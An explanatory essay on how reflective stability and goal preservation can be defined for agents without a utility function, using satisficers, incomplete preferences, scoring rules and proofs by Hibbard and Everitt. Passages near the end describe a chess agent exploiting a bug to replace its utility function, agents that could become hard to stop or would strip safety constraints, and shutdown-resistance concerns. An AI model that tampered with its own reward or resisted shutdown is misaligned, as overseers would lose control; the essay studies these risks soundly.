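# Defining reflective stability for agents without a utility function

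## What does reflective stability mean, and which agents lack a utility function?

Reflective stability is a concept from decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence. It applies to agents that can change how they make decisions, either by rewriting themselves or by building a successor to act in their place. Roughly, such an agent is reflectively stable if it keeps its current way of making decisions when it has the chance to change it.

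*Reflective degree of freedom* uses the standard example, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees that he would go on to kill after taking it, and he now rates that outcome low. His refusal depends on being able to compare the future in which he takes the pill with the one in which he doesn't. Most of the theory also assumes that the agent assigns a number to every outcome and takes the action with the highest average. Some agents have no such numbers, and some do not even have a ranking. For these agents, it is much less clear what it would mean to keep their way of choosing.

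### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a decision system reflectively consistent if it can approve the construction of a system like itself. He calls a property reflectively stable if systems with that property approve only successors that also have it. A consistent system may also approve something quite different from itself, which stability rules out. *Reflective stability*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, adds that an agent is always stable "in some regard". For example, it might keep its goals while replacing its method of reasoning.

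A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility (its average value, weighted by probability) reaches some threshold. Such an agent is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. Suppose its threshold is 10, and it expects a future worth 12 if it builds another satisficer and 20 if it builds a maximizer, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility. It may approve of building the satisficer, but it has no reason to reject the maximizer, because both options clear the threshold.

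Whether a satisficer can consistently remain one depends on the payoffs. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that becoming a maximizer is often the easiest way for a satisficer to reach its threshold, and a reader replied with a case in which it is the only way. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so staying as she is has an expected value of (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would hold out for the 10, and its expected value of (8 + 10)/2 = 9 meets the threshold. Sally can therefore meet her threshold by rewriting herself as a maximizer, but not by staying as she is. The case relies on her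 deciding one move at a time, because a satisficer that chose a whole strategy before the toss could plan to refuse the 9.

On Yudkowsky's account, a causal decision theorist (an agent that judges an act only by what the act causes) will approve only replacements that are not causal decision theorists, so it is not even consistent. By contrast, an agent that wants only to maximize paperclips will, under ordinary circumstances, approve only changes that preserve that aim. Wanting paperclips is therefore reflectively stable, though stability does not make an aim good.

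Usage varies. Demski (2024), in *Seeking collaborators*, uses "reflective consistency" for the whole problem of when one agent will choose to modify another. Demski also says that a set of properties "tiles" if their presence in both an agent and its successor guarantees that no self-modification will change them. The term refers to a pattern repeating from each agent to the next.

### What it takes to have a utility function

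A utility function summarizes the preferences an agent already has by assigning a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, over a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Numbers of this kind show only the order of an agent's preferences. If an agent prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, then 3, 2, 1 will do as utilities and so will 100, 2, 1. Averaging utilities over uncertain outcomes makes sense only if the sizes of the gaps between them are also meaningful. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to measure these gaps. Suppose the agent is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.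 If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, then Bangkok's utility is the weighted sum 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75, which is the lottery's expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive, and meet some further conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility.

An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Completeness is less plausible when the options are very different in kind. For example, someone might have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, which is different from judging the two exactly equal. Whether completeness is a real constraint depends on what "preference" means. If it means only what the agent would pick, completeness holds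 automatically, because an agent forced to choose will pick something. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and an agent can lack such a judgment even if it would pick one of the options.

An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it also finds A at least as good as C. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves her with her original stamp and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for a preferred swap, whatever she has already paid, and critics have questioned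 this assumption. Still, transitivity has more defenders than completeness, and the agents that matter most below either have incomplete preferences or don't rank options at all.

### Three agents without one

Suppose a flood planner judges outcomes by the number of homes protected and the hectares of wetland preserved. It prefers one outcome to another only if the outcome is no worse on either measure and better on at least one. Outcome P protects 50 homes and preserves 30 hectares. Outcome Q protects 80 homes and preserves 10 hectares. The planner has no preference between them. Outcome Q+ protects 80 homes and preserves 12 hectares. The planner prefers Q+ to Q but still has no preference between Q+ and P.

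No utility function can represent the planner's preferences. The planner prefers neither P nor Q to the other, so a utility function would have to give them the same number. For the same reason, it would have to give P and Q+ the same number. Q and Q+ would then have equal numbers, but the planner prefers Q+ to Q. The planner's preferences form a partial order, a ranking that is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked. Adding homes to hectares gives numbers that respect every preference the planner has (P 80, Q 90 and Q+ 92), but they also rank Q above P, although the planner has no preference between the two.

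The planner can still act by taking any undominated option, meaning one to which it strictly prefers no available alternative. It may take either P or Q, perhaps by tossing a coin. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that the coin toss does not resolve the choice, because the agent would have to come to prefer one of the options, and the toss does not give it a preference.

Other agents' choices don't follow any ranking. The most general way to describe these agents is with a choice function, a rule that takes any menu of options and returns those the agent may choose, always at least one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest. If she is offered the last apple in the bowl or nothing, she takes nothing, but if she is also offered an orange, she takes the apple. No ranking explains both choices, because the first requires taking nothing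 to rank above taking the apple, and the second requires the reverse. Erna violates property α, which requires that an option the agent may choose from a large menu stay choosable when other options are removed.

The standard reply, held by John Broome among others, is that if the other available options change how the agent sees an option, a full description of that option should include them. Taking the last apple and taking an apple while an orange remains would then be two different options, and Erna could rank both. This reply works, but if the same apple counts as a new option on every menu, a ranking learned from one menu can't be used to predict choices from the next.

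The flood planner satisfies property α but fails property β, which requires that if two options are both choosable from a small menu, then either both or neither remain choosable when the menu grows. The planner may choose P or Q when those are the only options, but when Q+ is added, it may still choose P and may no longer choose Q. An agent that satisfies both properties on every finite menu chooses as if from the top of a single complete and transitive ranking, so choices that violate either property are a sign that the agent has no such ranking.

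The remaining kind of agent never compares options with one another. Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a toy program that is either asked whether it would like some chocolate or shown another program's source code and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. The program wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. One simple winner says yes to chocolate and accepts a successor only if its code is identical to its own. This program doesn't rank acceptable successors.

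One could describe a yes-or-no procedure as a utility function that assigns 1 to "accept" and 0 to "refuse", and a commenter made a similar point about Armstrong's satisficer. This description works when at least one successor on the menu is acceptable. When none is, a maximizer may take any of them, since they tie for best, while Slepnev's program refuses them all. The description also fails for the satisficer if it assigns the 1s and 0s to outcomes rather than to options. With a threshold of 10, the satisficer may take either a sure 10 or an even gamble between 0 and 24, which has an expected utility of 12. An agent that scored each outcome 1 for reaching 10 and 0 for falling short, and maximized the average score, would have to take the sure 10. The satisficer does have a utility function in the sense of a scoring rule, but it does not maximize the score.

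### Notation, and three readings of "the agent keeps itself"

A common notation lets us ask the same question about all these agents. A *design* is a complete way of choosing that an agent could have, and d is the agent's present design. The *menu* M is the set of designs that the agent could have next, including d. C_d(M) is the set of designs in M that d may choose. If C_d(M) contains several designs, d permits each of them and does not determine which one the agent ends up with.

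The flood planner judges each design on the menu by the outcome it expects that design to produce, and C_d(M) contains the undominated designs. For an agent like Erna, C_d(M) is whatever the choice function returns. For a program like Slepnev's, it is the set of designs that the program accepts. That set can be empty, which the definition of a choice function forbids, and then the program carries on as it is. Such a program may therefore keep its current design by default but refuse that same design when someone proposes it, so the two cases have to be distinguished.

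"The agent keeps itself" can now mean any of the following:

- **d ∈ C_d(M):** the present design is among the permitted choices.
- **C_d(M) = {d}:** the present design is the only permitted choice.
- **Every design in C_d(M) has P,** where P is some property that d has.

Suppose the earlier satisficer, with a threshold of 10, has a menu of four designs: its present design d, worth 11; another satisficer, worth 12; a maximizer, worth 20; and a careless design, worth 6. Then C_d(M) contains every design except the careless one. The agent may keep d, so d is reflectively consistent on this menu, but it need not, since it may choose either of the other two permitted designs. It does not preserve the property "is a satisficer", because it may choose the maximizer, but it does preserve "scores outcomes by this utility function" if all three permitted designs use that function.

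Few designers want an agent that could never prefer an improved version of itself, so C_d(M) = {d} should not be treated as the ideal and the other readings as weaker substitutes. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can go on as it is and make 15 paperclips, or switch to a faster version of itself with the same goal and make 18. It may choose only the faster version, and then it fails d ∈ C_d(M). Yet its goal survives, and that is usually what people mean when they call such an agent stable.

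The property reading is thus the closest to Yudkowsky's reflective stability, but it describes only one design and one menu, while his notion is general. In the general version, a property P is reflectively stable if, for every design d that has P and every menu M that contains d, every design in C_d(M) also has P. In practice one limits the menus to some range, because an agent will give up almost anything if offered enough in return. One must also choose P carefully, because a trivial property, such as being a design of some kind, counts as stable simply because every successor has it.

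### Why the definition matters

Arguments that advanced AI would guard its goals usually concern utility maximizers. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found self-modification harmless exactly when the agent foresees its effects and judges the future by its current utility function. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched tiling results, also for agents that maximize expected utility. We can't infer from these arguments what an agent without a utility function would protect.

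Some researchers want to build such agents on purpose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a lexicographic utility for building an AI that is useful and will also let people shut it down. A lexicographic utility is a list of utility functions in which a later one counts only when the earlier ones tie. A designer who relies on features like these needs to know whether the agent would keep them. Demski worries that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its builders are in effect fighting it and must never give it that chance.

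It is also unclear whether the AI systems people already use have a single utility function. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains, such as countries and policies, and fitted one utility ranking per model and domain. The rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%. That is a good fit, but according to the paper's subtitle, there is a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior.

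*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines the choices that a single ranking gets wrong. If these were only noise around one set of scores, a model that picks i over j 70% of the time and j over k 80% of the time should pick i over k at least 80% of the time. On moral dilemmas, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b broke this rule by large margins more often than noise would explain. The paper also reports that several orderings predict language models' choices better than one does. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found large and persistent inconsistencies in six models' numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels. Those judgments were estimates of what a person would want, so they are weaker evidence about the models' own preferences.

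None of these results settles whether a model's preferences are incomplete. When an experimenter makes a model pick one of two outcomes, its answer looks like a preference even if it doesn't rank the two. A better test would copy the step from Q to Q+. The experimenter would find two outcomes that the model chooses between inconsistently, improve one of them slightly, and check whether the model now reliably picks it. If the model was indifferent before, it should now pick the improved outcome reliably. If its choices are still inconsistent, the pair was probably unranked.

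## What would make a definition of stability trivial?

A useful definition of reflective stability separates some designs from others, both for agents with a utility function and for agents without one. A definition can fail to do this in three ways. It is *vacuous* if every design, or nearly every one, satisfies it, and *empty* if none does. It *collapses* if the only designs that satisfy it are equivalent to one with a single complete ranking, because then agents like the flood planner can never be stable.

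Calling a design d stable if it may keep itself on at least one menu would make the definition trivial. A choice function has to return d on a menu that contains only d, so every agent with a choice function would count as stable.

Suppose instead we call a design d stable if C_d(M) = {d} on every menu M. Suppose a menu also contains a second design that differs from d only in how it would choose in a situation that will never arise. Both designs lead to the same outcome, so an agent that judges designs by their outcomes must permit both or neither, and no such agent can meet the definition. A design that always picked itself by name would still meet it, and a program that refuses every successor would keep itself by default, but neither would be comparing designs.

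A definition of stability can collapse because of a condition that sounds harmless. Suppose we call an agent stable if, whenever options are removed and some of those it could have chosen remain, it may choose exactly those. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that meeting it, like meeting properties α and β together, requires a complete and transitive ranking (recounted in Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009, *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*). The flood planner fails this condition on the same menus on which it failed property β, because its ranking has gaps. Those gaps have nothing to do with how it would treat its own design. Collapse can be harder to foresee, as in the theorem that only dictatorial rules select themselves under certain conditions.

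### Writing the menu into the outcome

A definition that looks demanding can also become trivial if we are free to redescribe the agent's options. An agent might pick x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. In Brandt and Harrenstein's example, a diner chooses apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse.

Like Erna's choices, these violate property α (contraction consistency), because the diner may choose brownies from the larger menu but not once the mousse is gone. No utility function over the desserts can fit both choices.

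Now let each outcome include the menu it came from, as in Broome's reply about Erna's apple. The agent then has five outcomes in all:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| x, chosen from {x, y} | 1 |
| y, chosen from {x, y} | 0 |
| x, chosen from {x, y, z} | 0 |
| y, chosen from {x, y, z} | 1 |
| z, chosen from {x, y, z} | 0 |

An agent that maximizes this function picks x from the pair and y from the triple, as the original agent does. The same method works for any choice function if we assign 1 to every option the agent may choose from a given menu and 0 to the rest. Property α no longer rules anything out, because it compares what an agent does with the same option on two menus, and no option now appears on more than one menu.

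Cyclic preferences disappear in the same way. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, splits A into "A when the alternative is B", which goes to the top of the ranking, and "A when the alternative is C", which goes to the bottom. The new ranking is transitive, and the procedure works whatever A, B and C are. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be Moderate?*, concluded that if anyone may split outcomes like this, consistency does not limit which of the available options a person may prefer.

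The problem is just as serious for a theory of stability. On many accounts of goal preservation, an agent is stable if its successor has the same utility function. Including the menu in the description of an outcome doesn't by itself make that condition trivial, because two agents that choose differently from the same menu still need different functions. But if outcomes can include the menu, they can presumably also include the date or the design of the agent that chose, and then one function will fit both agents.

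In the example of Gandhi's pill, Gandhi spares people before he takes the pill and kills them afterwards. We can define a function that assigns 1 to sparing people before the pill, 1 to swallowing the pill, 1 to killing people after it, and 0 to everything else. If Gandhi took the pill, he would maximize this function at every stage, so described this way, his utility function never changed. We can build a similar function for any agent and any successor. If we can distinguish outcomes this finely, requiring the successor to have the same utility function excludes no successor.

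### Which differences between outcomes count?

Banning redescription would be too strict, because the first description may have left out something the agent cares about, as it did with Erna. One of Amartya Sen's examples is a modest person who won't take the largest slice of cake, so their choice depends on the other slices. Brandt and Harrenstein suggest that this person is really choosing between pairs, each made up of a slice and the slices left for others. Unlike the table of utilities, that description can turn out to be wrong. It implies that the person will take a given slice more readily when a bigger one remains, and we could check this with a cake they have never seen.

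Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. The same choices can look confused or sensible depending on what the agent was trying to do.

Broome proposes to limit how finely we divide outcomes by counting two as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. If he is right, he has reason to treat staying at home as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not, and his preferences are then transitive. The proposal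 also implies, as we want, that the pill changes Gandhi's utility function. The mere fact that a killing happens after the pill doesn't make it rational to prefer it, so killings before and after the pill count as the same outcome.

The proposal is harder to apply in less clear cases. In a variation that Filipović discusses, Maurice isn't worried about cowardice. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down a trip to see real ones. To decide whether feeling silly makes "home" two outcomes, we have to know whether the feeling changes how good it is to stay at home. But we can't know that without already knowing whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two cases differently.

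Letting the agent decide which outcomes to distinguish doesn't help much either. Filipović describes an investor, Herb, who only wants a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates certain pairings. James Dreier proposed testing such people with hypothetical choices, such as whether Maurice would still choose home over the mountains if cowardice didn't come into it, but Herb can give suitable answers for every hypothetical pair. Mamou proposes that the description include everything the agent finds relevant from the start, but Herb finds the pairings relevant. If the agent's interests alone decide, almost any pattern of choice passes. Otherwise, we need a theory of which interests count, and consistency alone can't provide one. Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity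 hold only in some domains.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proposes training AI agents with incomplete preferences so that they won't pay to influence when they are shut down, is less worried about redescription. Thornley agrees that we can always reinterpret what an agent's preferences are about so that it satisfies the axioms of expected utility, but replies that this doesn't harm the proposal. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavors, it has paid to end up where it started, and we might expect a capable agent to stop, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it may have got what it wanted. So we can't predict anything from arguments that capable agents will come to maximize utility until we specify what the agent's preferences are about. Once we have, we can observe that its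 preferences are incomplete. And an agent that won't pay to influence its shutdown still won't after someone writes down a utility function that fits its behavior.

I think that reply succeeds, but only for properties that we can state without mentioning a utility function. Redescribing the outcomes doesn't change whether an agent "won't pay to delay shutdown", but it can change whether the agent "has the same utility function" as its successor. On either Broome's view or Thornley's, a definition of stability needs a list of outcomes that is fixed in advance and used for both the agent and its successor. The person asking about stability can supply that list without settling which preferences are rational. For example, someone who worries about Gandhi's pill wants to know how many people will die, and doesn't need to distinguish outcomes by date.

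### Rules that support themselves

Even with the outcomes fixed, stability may be too easy to achieve. The condition d ∈ C_d(M) uses the agent's method of choosing to judge that same method, so a bad method may do as well as a good one.

Philosophers ran into this problem while trying to justify induction. In the 1950s Max Black defended what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls self-supporting inductive arguments. In ordinary induction, we infer from "most observed As have been B" that the next A will probably be B. Black applied this rule to its own record, arguing that it has usually succeeded and so will probably succeed next time. The conclusion isn't one of the premises, so the argument isn't circular in the usual sense.

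Wesley Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, replied with the opposite rule, counterinduction, which infers from "most observed As have not been B" that the next A will probably be B. Counterinduction has usually failed, so by its own reasoning it will probably succeed next time. It would undermine itself only if it started to succeed. Because counterinduction fails exactly where induction succeeds, each rule supports itself on the same evidence.

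Black answered that we have independent reasons to reject counterinduction, and that a self-supporting argument can only strengthen a rule we already have some reason to accept. Salmon thought this gave up the interesting claim, because the independent reasons would then separate the good rule from the bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes a more modest defense and quotes David Papineau's remark that the argument is "not supposed to do very much". The argument won't persuade a skeptic or a counterinductivist, but it lets people who already use induction check that their beliefs fit together.

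Long-run performance does separate the two rules. Salmon (1957), in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, pointed out that if the frequency of an event settles to a limit, ordinary induction will eventually give estimates as close to that limit as we like. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time in the long run. Someone who estimates the frequency of heads by the observed frequency will end up near 0.8. Someone who subtracts the observed frequency from 1, which is a simple form of counterinduction, will end up near 0.2 and stay there. The two agree in the long run only if the limit is one half. This comparison doesn't rely on using either rule to evaluate itself. It does assume that a limit exists, and it guarantees nothing about the next toss.

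### How many methods pass?

So far this shows that one bad rule can endorse itself. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis asked how many methods do. He called a method of forming beliefs immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. He compared the problem to choosing between consumer magazines that each rank consumer magazines. Ranking itself first doesn't make a magazine trustworthy, since a crystal ball can also report that crystal balls are reliable. But a magazine that ranks a competitor first is worse, because anyone who trusted it completely would switch to the competitor. Lewis concluded that immodesty is necessary for stable trust but not sufficient, because "immodesty is too easy to come by".

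Lewis then counted the immodest methods in a family that Rudolf Carnap had studied. Each method has a number λ that sets how cautiously it learns. To estimate how common each kind of thing is, the method adds λ imaginary observations, divided equally among the kinds, to the real ones. If 10 balls are drawn from an urn and 8 are red and 2 are black, the method with λ = 0 puts the chance that the next ball is red at 8/10 = 0.8. The method with λ = 10 adds five imaginary red balls and five imaginary black ones, which gives 13/20 = 0.65.

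Using a measure of accuracy based on average squared error, Lewis proved that exactly one method in Carnap's family is immodest on any given sample. If the sample is empty, or contains only one kind of thing, that method is the one with λ = 0. After a single red ball, it is certain that the next ball will be red, and Lewis thought trusting it would be plainly unreasonable. If only immodest methods in the family are acceptable, and the one immodest method is unreasonable, then no method is acceptable and the combined requirement is empty in the sense used here. Lewis preferred to keep immodesty as a requirement and look for another measure of accuracy, though he also considered widening the family.

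Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that the result came from a conceptual mistake. As Lewis explained in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), Spielman proposed that a method should estimate its accuracy only over circumstances that the evidence hasn't ruled out. With that change, every method in the family is immodest on any evidence. Spielman concluded that the criterion was "of no value". That is right if the aim is to pick one method from the family, but Lewis's point about stable trust survives, because immodesty can still be required even if every candidate has it.

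Both versions used the same candidates and the same question. Changing how the methods estimate accuracy was enough to make all the candidates pass instead of just one.

### The yardstick decides

A forecaster thinks there is a 0.7 chance of rain tomorrow and can choose a successor that will announce some number q as that chance. The forecaster wants the successor with the lowest expected penalty. A credence (a degree of belief) endorses itself if no other announcement has a lower expected penalty than announcing that credence.

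Under the Brier penalty, the successor pays the square of the difference between its announcement and the result, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster expects:

- from announcing 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
- from announcing 0.9: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

The forecaster therefore prefers a successor with the same credence, whatever that credence is. If the forecaster's credence is p and the successor's is q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The choice of q affects only the second term, which is smallest when q = p.

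Now suppose the penalty is the absolute error, meaning the plain distance between the announcement and the result. The forecaster expects:

- from announcing 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42
- from announcing 1: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30

It now prefers a successor that is certain of rain. In general, the expected penalty is p + q(1 − 2p), which falls as q rises if p is above 0.5 and rises with q if p is below 0.5. A forecaster whose p is not 0.5 therefore prefers a successor that announces whichever of 0 or 1 is nearer to p. If p is exactly 0.5, every announcement has the same expected penalty, so the forecaster endorses every possible successor equally, including one that announces 0.5.

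We can even choose a penalty under which no forecaster passes. If the successor earns the squared error as a reward, each forecaster prefers the successor to announce a value as far from the forecaster's own credence as possible.

| What the successor pays or earns | Best announcement if the credence is 0.7 | Credences that endorse themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the squared error (Brier) | 0.7 | All of them |
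| Pays the absolute error | 1 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| Earns the squared error | 0 | None |

Whether self-endorsement excludes anything therefore depends on the yardstick. Every one of these forecasters passes the test with the first yardstick, some pass with the second, and none pass with the third. A yardstick that excludes only some forecasters may still be a bad one. Under absolute error, a forecaster that gives rain a probability of 0.7 hands over to one that is certain of rain. The new forecaster endorses itself and so is stable, but no new evidence supports the move from 0.7 to certainty.

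Penalties like Brier's are called strictly proper, which *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) explains as, roughly, the condition that each probability has the highest expected accuracy when that expectation is calculated using the probability itself. Such penalties are popular partly because they give a forecaster no reason to announce anything but its real credence. But if we choose a penalty because it lets every credence endorse itself, we can't then treat self-endorsement as evidence for a particular credence. There may be other reasons to choose such a penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two attempts to characterize measures of inaccuracy, both of which single out the Brier score.

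The result also depends on which alternatives the agent compares itself with. A forecaster with credence 0.7 prefers announcing 0.7 to announcing any other fixed number, but it would give way to a successor that could look at a perfect barometer, because it expects that successor to receive no penalty. *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (2023) considers a stricter principle of this kind, on which a rational credence function must also expect to do better than some alternatives defined over different propositions.

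The forecasters above all share one standard. Agents with different goals usually don't, which makes it even easier for each to endorse itself. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines its title phrase as a property that can take several values, where an agent with any one of them wants to keep the value it has. Utility functions are the main example, as with Gandhi and the paperclip maximizer. An agent with certain prior probabilities likewise wants successors with the same priors, or with those priors updated on new evidence. Yudkowsky suggests that some decision theories behave this way too.

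Self-improvement therefore won't correct these properties. An AI that plays poker badly or misunderstands general relativity has a reason to fix the problem whatever its goals are, but an AI that wants paperclips has no such reason to want something else. On Yudkowsky's account, a causal decision theorist fails the test of self-endorsement, so the test does exclude something, but we can't use it to choose among the designs that pass. In the discussion under the Arbital article, a commenter suggested avoiding the problem by building an AI that defers to human judgment about its priors and decision theory, and so would be willing to replace the ones it started with. Yudkowsky doubted this would work, because the system might learn a model of human judgment that worked in training but failed in unusual cases.

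The right standard is less clear for agents without a utility function. A forecaster might put the chance of rain somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8 and not settle on a number. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for such imprecise credences. The Brier penalty guarantees that a forecaster at exactly 0.7 will endorse itself, but no numerical penalty can guarantee this for every imprecise forecaster. Some philosophers respond by no longer requiring that a single number measure accuracy. Others keep the number and accept a weaker kind of self-endorsement, in which a forecaster need not expect to do strictly better than all its rivals.

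## Where do the standard proofs of goal preservation use a utility function?

An agent deciding whether to change its goals can only judge the change by the goals it has now. If it changed them, its future self would work toward something else, which is usually worse by its present goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) traces this argument back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007 and Omohundro in 2008. Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. It can even replace its utility function if it can prove that the replacement is useful according to its current one.

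There are exceptions, especially when other agents respond to an agent's goals. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that might want to acquire the goal of always honoring contracts, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it.

The informal argument seems to need only a comparison between two futures, but an agent with gaps in its ranking may be unable to compare them. Suppose the flood planner expects outcome P (50 homes, 30 hectares) if it stays as it is, and outcome Q (80 homes, 10 hectares) if it starts caring only about homes. It has no preference between P and Q, so it has no objection to losing its concern for wetlands. The mathematical versions also depend on a utility function in other places.

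### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved one version. A policy maps each history of actions and observations to an action and the policy that the agent will use next. The value of a policy is the utility of the present history plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged over the observations the agent might make. The agent's policy, π\*, picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value. If keeping π\* ties for best, the agent keeps it. Hibbard's reason is that self-modification takes effort, so it should strictly increase value.

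Hibbard also assumes that the discount rate is constant and that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program. Under these conditions π\* never replaces itself. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that after some history, π\* takes action a′ and switches to another policy, π′. Because of the tie rule, this must be worth strictly more than taking a′ and keeping π\*.
2. Both values are averages over the observations that might follow a′, with the same probabilities. If the average for π′ is higher, then π′ must be worth more than π\* after at least one of those observations.
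3. The utility of the history up to that point is the same for both policies, so we can subtract it and cancel the discount. What π′ picks next is therefore worth more than what π\* picks next.
4. But π\* always picks whatever is worth most, which is a contradiction.

The second step can fail for an agent that uses more than one measure. Suppose the planner will learn whether the winter is wet or dry, which are equally likely, and compares policies by their average results. In each kind of winter it will have two options:

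| | Wet winter | Dry winter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the planner will pick if it stays as it is | 50 homes, 30 hectares | 60 homes, 0 hectares | 55 homes, 15 hectares |
| What a rewrite would make it pick | 80 homes, 10 hectares | 50 homes, 30 hectares | 65 homes, 20 hectares |

In either winter, the planner has no preference between the two options, so its rule allows the choices in the first row. But before it knows the weather, it strictly prefers the second row, which is better on both measures. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself, even though it would not rank the rewritten planner's result above its own in either winter.

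No single utility function with a fixed value for each home and each hectare would lead to this. Taking the first row's option in a wet winter gives up 30 homes for 20 hectares, so a hectare must be worth at least 1.5 homes. Taking it in a dry winter gives up 30 hectares for 10 homes, so a hectare can be worth at most a third of a home.

### What the agent has to foresee

Everitt and three coauthors later proved a result that doesn't need Hibbard's tie rule. The 2018 review lists the result's three assumptions: the agent judges the future by its current utility function, it can predict how a modification will change its later behavior, and the utility function doesn't itself reward modification.

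Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. As an illustration, suppose each move counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a steady reward of r per move is worth r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r. If the agent keeps trying to win, it earns 0.5 per move, which is worth 5. If it uses the bug, it stops trying and earns 0.1 per move, which is worth 1 by the original function.

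| Type of agent | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of replacing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: judges each future by the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant: uses its current function but assumes its behavior won't change | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic: uses its current function and foresees the change in its behavior | 5 | 1 | Leaves it alone |

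The hedonistic agent breaks the first assumption. In the worst case, it ends up caring only about surviving to enjoy its new rewards, and could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent breaks the second assumption. It doesn't want to change, but nothing deters it from damaging itself by accident. We could break the third assumption by giving the realistic agent a bonus worth 6 for rewriting itself. Replacing its utility function would then be worth 1 + 6 = 7, and the agent would do it.

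Some common kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, break these assumptions. According to the 2018 review, model-free agents, which learn without a model of the world, violate the first assumption. Off-policy agents such as Q-learners violate the second because they assume that they will act optimally in future whatever happens to their software. The third is most likely to fail when the agent learns its reward function.

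Everitt and coauthors satisfy the third assumption by defining utility only over what the agent does in the world and what it perceives, not over its modifications. This excludes the contrived utility function that gave Gandhi a point for swallowing the pill. They also assume that the agent's predictions about the world don't depend on its modifications, much as Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program.

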